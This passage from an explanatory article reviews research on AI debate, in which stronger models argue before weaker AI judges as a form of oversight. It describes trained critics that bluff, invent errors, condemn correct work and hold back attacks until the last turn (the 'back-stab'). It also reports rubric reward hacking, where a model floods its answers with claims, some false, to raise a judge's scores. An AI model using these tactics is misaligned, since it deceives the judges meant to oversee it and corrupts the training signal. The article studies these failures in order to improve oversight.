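A rebuttal lets the proposer, which is the stronger model and already knows the solution, refute the critic's bluffs so that the judge doesn't have to. This would explain why rebuttals help only judges that can't refute the bluffs themselves. But besides explaining, the proposer also used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct, so some of the improvement may have come from matching the critic's tone. Kenton and colleagues say that neither side's tactics were what they had hoped for, and regard the result as tentative support for extra turns.

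In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge became less reliable. Despite this, the proposer soon abandoned its instructions and solved the problems correctly, presumably because that was the easier way to win. Its peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with ordinary instructions. This was a mild test, however, because a model that had learned to deceive might not stop as easily as one that was only instructed to.

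### What a limit costs an honest critic

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to understand it. The judge would then reward a wrong answer that a longer critique could have exposed. They see the limits as a way to keep the two sides balanced when using current models, and want to find a less restrictive way to do so.

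Some subtle errors can be refuted within the limit. In one problem, two quantities added up to 8, and the task was to minimize their product, which shrinks as the quantities move apart. The proposer assumed that one of them could fall to about 3.62, which would make the product about 15.86. In about 70 words, the critic pointed out that no positive numbers satisfying the problem's conditions could produce that value. The critic didn't have to find the true minimum, which is about 15.97. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed with the critic.

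This error was easy to explain because it was a single false assumption. Explaining an error that only appears after working through a dozen cases might take more than 150 words. The paper gives no example of a limit stopping a valid critique, and no estimate of how often this happens. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that it wasn't a major problem on these questions, although one run per limit is weak evidence.

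The judging rule also makes the critic's job harder. Only the final answer counts, so finding a gap in the reasoning isn't enough to show that the solution should lose. The answer may still be right, and the judge may have to work it out independently to be sure. This makes the critic less useful, since it was supposed to spare the judge that work.

Even a critic with an incentive to be truthful had trouble persuading the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic became reasonably good at saying whether each solution was right when it was rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. They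 didn't test whether a longer explanation would have helped.

One alternative is to limit the number of claims instead of words. *RLAC* (2025) describes a training method in which the critic names one requirement that a piece of writing probably fails to meet, and a separate checker decides whether the writing meets it. A debate could use the same rule and let the critic explain its one objection at whatever length it needs. The critic would gain nothing from extra objections, as in the single-step challenge. The rule wouldn't stop a critic from padding its one objection, and it needs a checker that can reliably judge that objection.

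### Questions without checkable answers

The researchers chose mathematics so that they could measure reward hacking, but debate is most useful for tasks without known answers, such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing competing values. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one on such tasks. The judge that rejected the objection about the logarithms could do the algebra itself, but no calculation could settle a critic's claim that a summary neglects the most important theme of a book.

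In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a reason to take this warning seriously. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them to debate. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that combines accuracy on right and wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. In those pairs, the judge also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. A judge that can't test a claim may have to do the same. They leave open whether their findings extend to questions that are harder to check.

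*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of what can happen on such questions when a model trains against an AI judge with no critic. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer open-ended questions on medicine and science, and a judge scored each answer against a checklist written for that question. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its scores kept rising, but three stronger models' scores for the same answers soon levelled off. On the medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the checklist points that the judge newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end.

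The problem was smaller with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, where the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. But the checklists encouraged flooding. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the judge who counts unanswered claims, since each extra claim could earn points and a false one lost few.

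In that study, the side giving the answer did the flooding, so limiting only a critic's words wouldn't have prevented it. The DeepMind proposer could write at any length because a single final answer decided the verdict. An essay or a medical explanation has no such answer, so a developer might need to limit its length or deduct points for false claims. A critic could help find those claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test one.

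Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try debate on tasks that are harder to check. To measure the results, they suggest using a more powerful judge, which takes no part in the training, as a stand-in for the truth. That judge's instructions could decide the outcome. When Mahmoud and colleagues had their three strong models compare medical answers using the checklist, the models chose the trained version on 86% of the questions. Without the checklist, they chose the original, untrained version on 78%.

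## Who speaks last, and whether more rounds help

The rebuttal that helped DeepMind's weakened judge added a turn to the debate and gave the last word to the proposer instead of the critic. Either change could have helped. Whoever speaks last can make claims that nobody can answer, however many turns came before.

Two 2024 papers found little benefit from more rounds of debate. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind team ran some debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and others in which both sides wrote at the same time. Judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats, or between debates with one turn per side and debates with three. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had GPT-4 Turbo debate itself for up to six rounds. AI judges were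 most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 Turbo became significantly less accurate after that. Neither study trained its debaters to win, and the DeepMind team warned that trained models might make better use of later rounds.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues found an advantage for the second speaker. Four models argued in pairs before an AI judge over 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. In a 2026 study of science debates, the same group had both sides write simultaneously to avoid this bias.

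Some of the second speaker's advantage may have come from how the researchers assigned sides. One model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and it often switched sides to please that judge, although the real judge had no such views. The opponent got the other side, which was often the one that model had originally preferred. If the model that chose also opened the debate, the second speaker often had the easier case. The choice of side mattered because the judge favoured the same side of a given question about 86% of the time, whichever model defended it. People who judged Liu and colleagues' detective debates seemed to favour the first speaker, so going last may not help with every judge.

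### A critic that saved its attack for the end

At about the same time as Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, both to solve mathematics problems and to attack the solutions. The problems came from the two hardest levels of a standard collection of competition problems. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or the original version of the Qwen model.

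In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. In the four-turn version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again, so the critic spoke last in both versions.

With Llama as the judge, both versions produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate than training on the true answers. With Qwen as the judge, all the methods did about equally well. Qwen could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

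The judges became less accurate even though the solutions improved. After the first 50 steps of four-turn training, the Llama judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the four-turn version, it also learned what the researchers call a "back-stab". It first agreed that the solution looked correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, then declared it wrong in the final turn.

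The back-stab works for the same reason as a late flood of claims, even though the critic only repeats one vague accusation. In both cases, the opponent has no turn left to respond. Policy debate bans new arguments in rebuttals to prevent this, but none of the experiments described here included such a ban.

### Why the solutions still improved

The training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each according to how far it scored above or below their average. Suppose four are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so the average is 60% and a correct solution scores 30 points above it. Later, the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average is now 12.5% and a correct solution scores 7.5 points above it, so the proposer gets a weaker signal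 that still favours correct solutions.

These acceptance rates are invented, but they show how a judge can reject most correct solutions and still be useful. The training signal disappears only when the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often, which is close to what happened in DeepMind's early runs without a word limit.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens, or several hundred words, for this reason. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to solve problems in fewer tokens. Wells and colleagues also report only one run of each method, and they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for training without a critic. They did not compare their trained critic with an untrained one.

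### Two untested remedies

Wells and colleagues blame the spurious attacks on two features of the rules. The critic gets no reward for admitting that a solution is correct, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an attack is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They had not tested either idea, and did not know whether fixing this problem would expose subtler ones.

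To apply a penalty, someone has to decide which attacks are spurious. If the weak judge decides, the proposer has a reason to call every attack spurious, and the judge may penalize a critic who has found a real mistake.

If both sides gave their final statements simultaneously, the critic would lose the advantage of seeing everything the proposer wrote. But neither side could answer the other's final statement, so the critic could still agree at first and attack at the end. Banning new objections in the final statement would prevent this. The judge would have to recognise that an objection is new, which should usually be easier than deciding whether it is true.

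### When the critic's first speech is enough

Elasky and colleagues used gentler rules. The critic first decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. Both sides then wrote two rounds of speeches, simultaneously in each round. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three pairs, removing the speeches made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict on 94–99% of problems with or without them.

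A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers reran one successful pair with a judge as large as the critic. The benefit of debate fell from 14 points to about 3 because the larger judge did much better without a critic, while the judge's score with a critic barely changed.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims, and Elasky and colleagues looked for signs of such checking in a sample of correct verdicts. In the successful pairs, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the sampled verdicts after a full debate. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of the sampled verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when it also heard a critic.

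Even a judge that checks may rely heavily on the critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, that the judge in one successful pair scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that much of the judge's behaviour is "rubber stamping". The gap exaggerates the critic's influence, because problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. But if the judge has mostly accepted the critic's first opinion, later speeches have little effect on its verdict.

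The update added mathematics problems, and its scores show what the later speeches did with and without an opponent. Without a critic, the proposer used them to defend its own solution. The table gives the change in the judge's score, in points out of 100, compared with leaving the later speeches out:

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Later speeches with a critic | Later speeches without a critic |
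|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | −1.9 | −10.6 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.9 | −6.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −5.0 | −8.4 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | −1.3 | +3.1 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −1.3 | +1.2 |

In mathematics, letting the proposer continue unopposed lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that these one-sided defences led judges to accept wrong answers. With a critic present, the later speeches did less damage but rarely helped.

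For gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 6.4 points higher after a full debate (0.746) than after a one-sided defence. It scored slightly higher still when it read only the solution (0.750), so the critic had only undone the harm caused by the extra defence.

One commenter objected that this wasn't really adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer. The authors agreed, though they also plan to train models under competitive rules. A critic that gains nothing from a false attack has no reason to save one for the last turn, so we can learn little from these results about how a trained critic would use that turn.

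### Keeping the most convincing answer

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, looked for a method that used less compute to predict what debate training would reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After each exchange, a weaker AI judge gave a probability that the solution was correct. The researchers calculated how often the most convincing of up to 20 solutions was correct. If the most convincing solutions are often wrong, training with the same judge would probably reward wrong answers.

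Generating all this text cost about $500 per question, and the main experiment had only 28 questions. Ten were programming problems, and the rest were visual puzzles and proofs for the proof checker Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

Without a critique, picking more convincing solutions to the programming problems made the chosen answer less likely to be correct. Adding a critique reversed this and also improved the choice of Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. The proposer also convinced the judge more often on the proofs, so the rebuttals seem to have helped wrong proofs pass.

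Extra computation doesn't explain all of the benefit. Gould and colleagues also let the proposer reason for as long as the longest debate before answering. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the proofs. The researchers found broadly similar patterns on a second, randomly chosen set of 30 questions.

Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference to accuracy, and neither did choosing the most convincing rebuttal. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

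A programming example shows why a rebuttal can help the wrong side. The task was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposed formula was wrong. One critique contained a miscalculation that made the formula appear to fit a small case, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The judge's estimate fell to zero with another critique, according to which the formula gives 6 for a network with one centre and two outer points, but the right answer is 4.

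Gould and colleagues describe the second critique as a successful counterexample. The critic was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong value for the answer. The right answer is 5, because the first move reaches one outer point, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other outer point takes three more moves on average. A rebuttal could truthfully have pointed out the critic's mistake while defending a program that was still wrong.

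Extra claims sometimes hurt the critic too. To save money, the researchers had turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge was suspicious. The effect was similar to that of the judge who deducts points for each refuted claim, except that the critic refuted its own.

### A chance to refute, or room for new claims

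The experiments gave the last word to different sides and measured different things:

| Experiment | Were the debaters trained to win? | Last word | What the later turns did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues | Yes | Critic | The critic saved its attack for the end |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Both sides at once | Verdicts barely changed |
| Gould and colleagues | No, but the judge's favourites were selected | Proposer, if there was a rebuttal | Chosen answers improved on two of three tasks |
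| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Proposer, if there was a rebuttal | Helped a weakened judge but not the normal one |

Wells and colleagues trained their critic, which gave it many chances to learn that a late attack wins. Because Elasky and colleagues used an untrained critic, the absence of a last-word problem in their experiment is weak evidence that trained models wouldn't develop one. Elasky and colleagues also measured the judge's verdicts, while Gould and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers the judge ranked highest. A rebuttal could leave most verdicts unchanged and still affect which of 20 solutions the judge ranks first.

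A small example shows the effect of the order of turns separately from their number. Suppose each speech after the solution has room for three objections or three answers. If the debate ends after two turns, the critic has made three false objections and the proposer has had no chance to answer them. A third turn lets the proposer answer all three. If the critic may raise new objections in a fourth turn, three are again left unanswered. If the critic may only defend its earlier objections, every objection has already been answered. Adding further pairs of turns doesn't change this pattern, but it gives the judge more to read.

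Now suppose that each answer takes as much space as three objections. The proposer's single reply then answers only one objection and leaves two unanswered. A longer reply would solve this, but another pair of equal turns would not if the critic could keep adding objections.

Giving the proposer the last word protects a correct solution from late attacks, but it also lets the proposer defend a wrong one without rebuttal. The judge then has to distinguish a good answer from one that is merely confident, and the judge of the Lean proofs seems to have had difficulty doing this.

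A developer can also ask for more critiques without making any debate longer. In a follow-up to the main experiment, one of the Arcadia researchers averaged the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of the same solution. This improved the choice of solutions much more than searching for the single most damaging critique did. The judge reads each critique separately, so a bluff in one critique affects only one score. Averaging wouldn't help much against a trained critic that bluffs every time.
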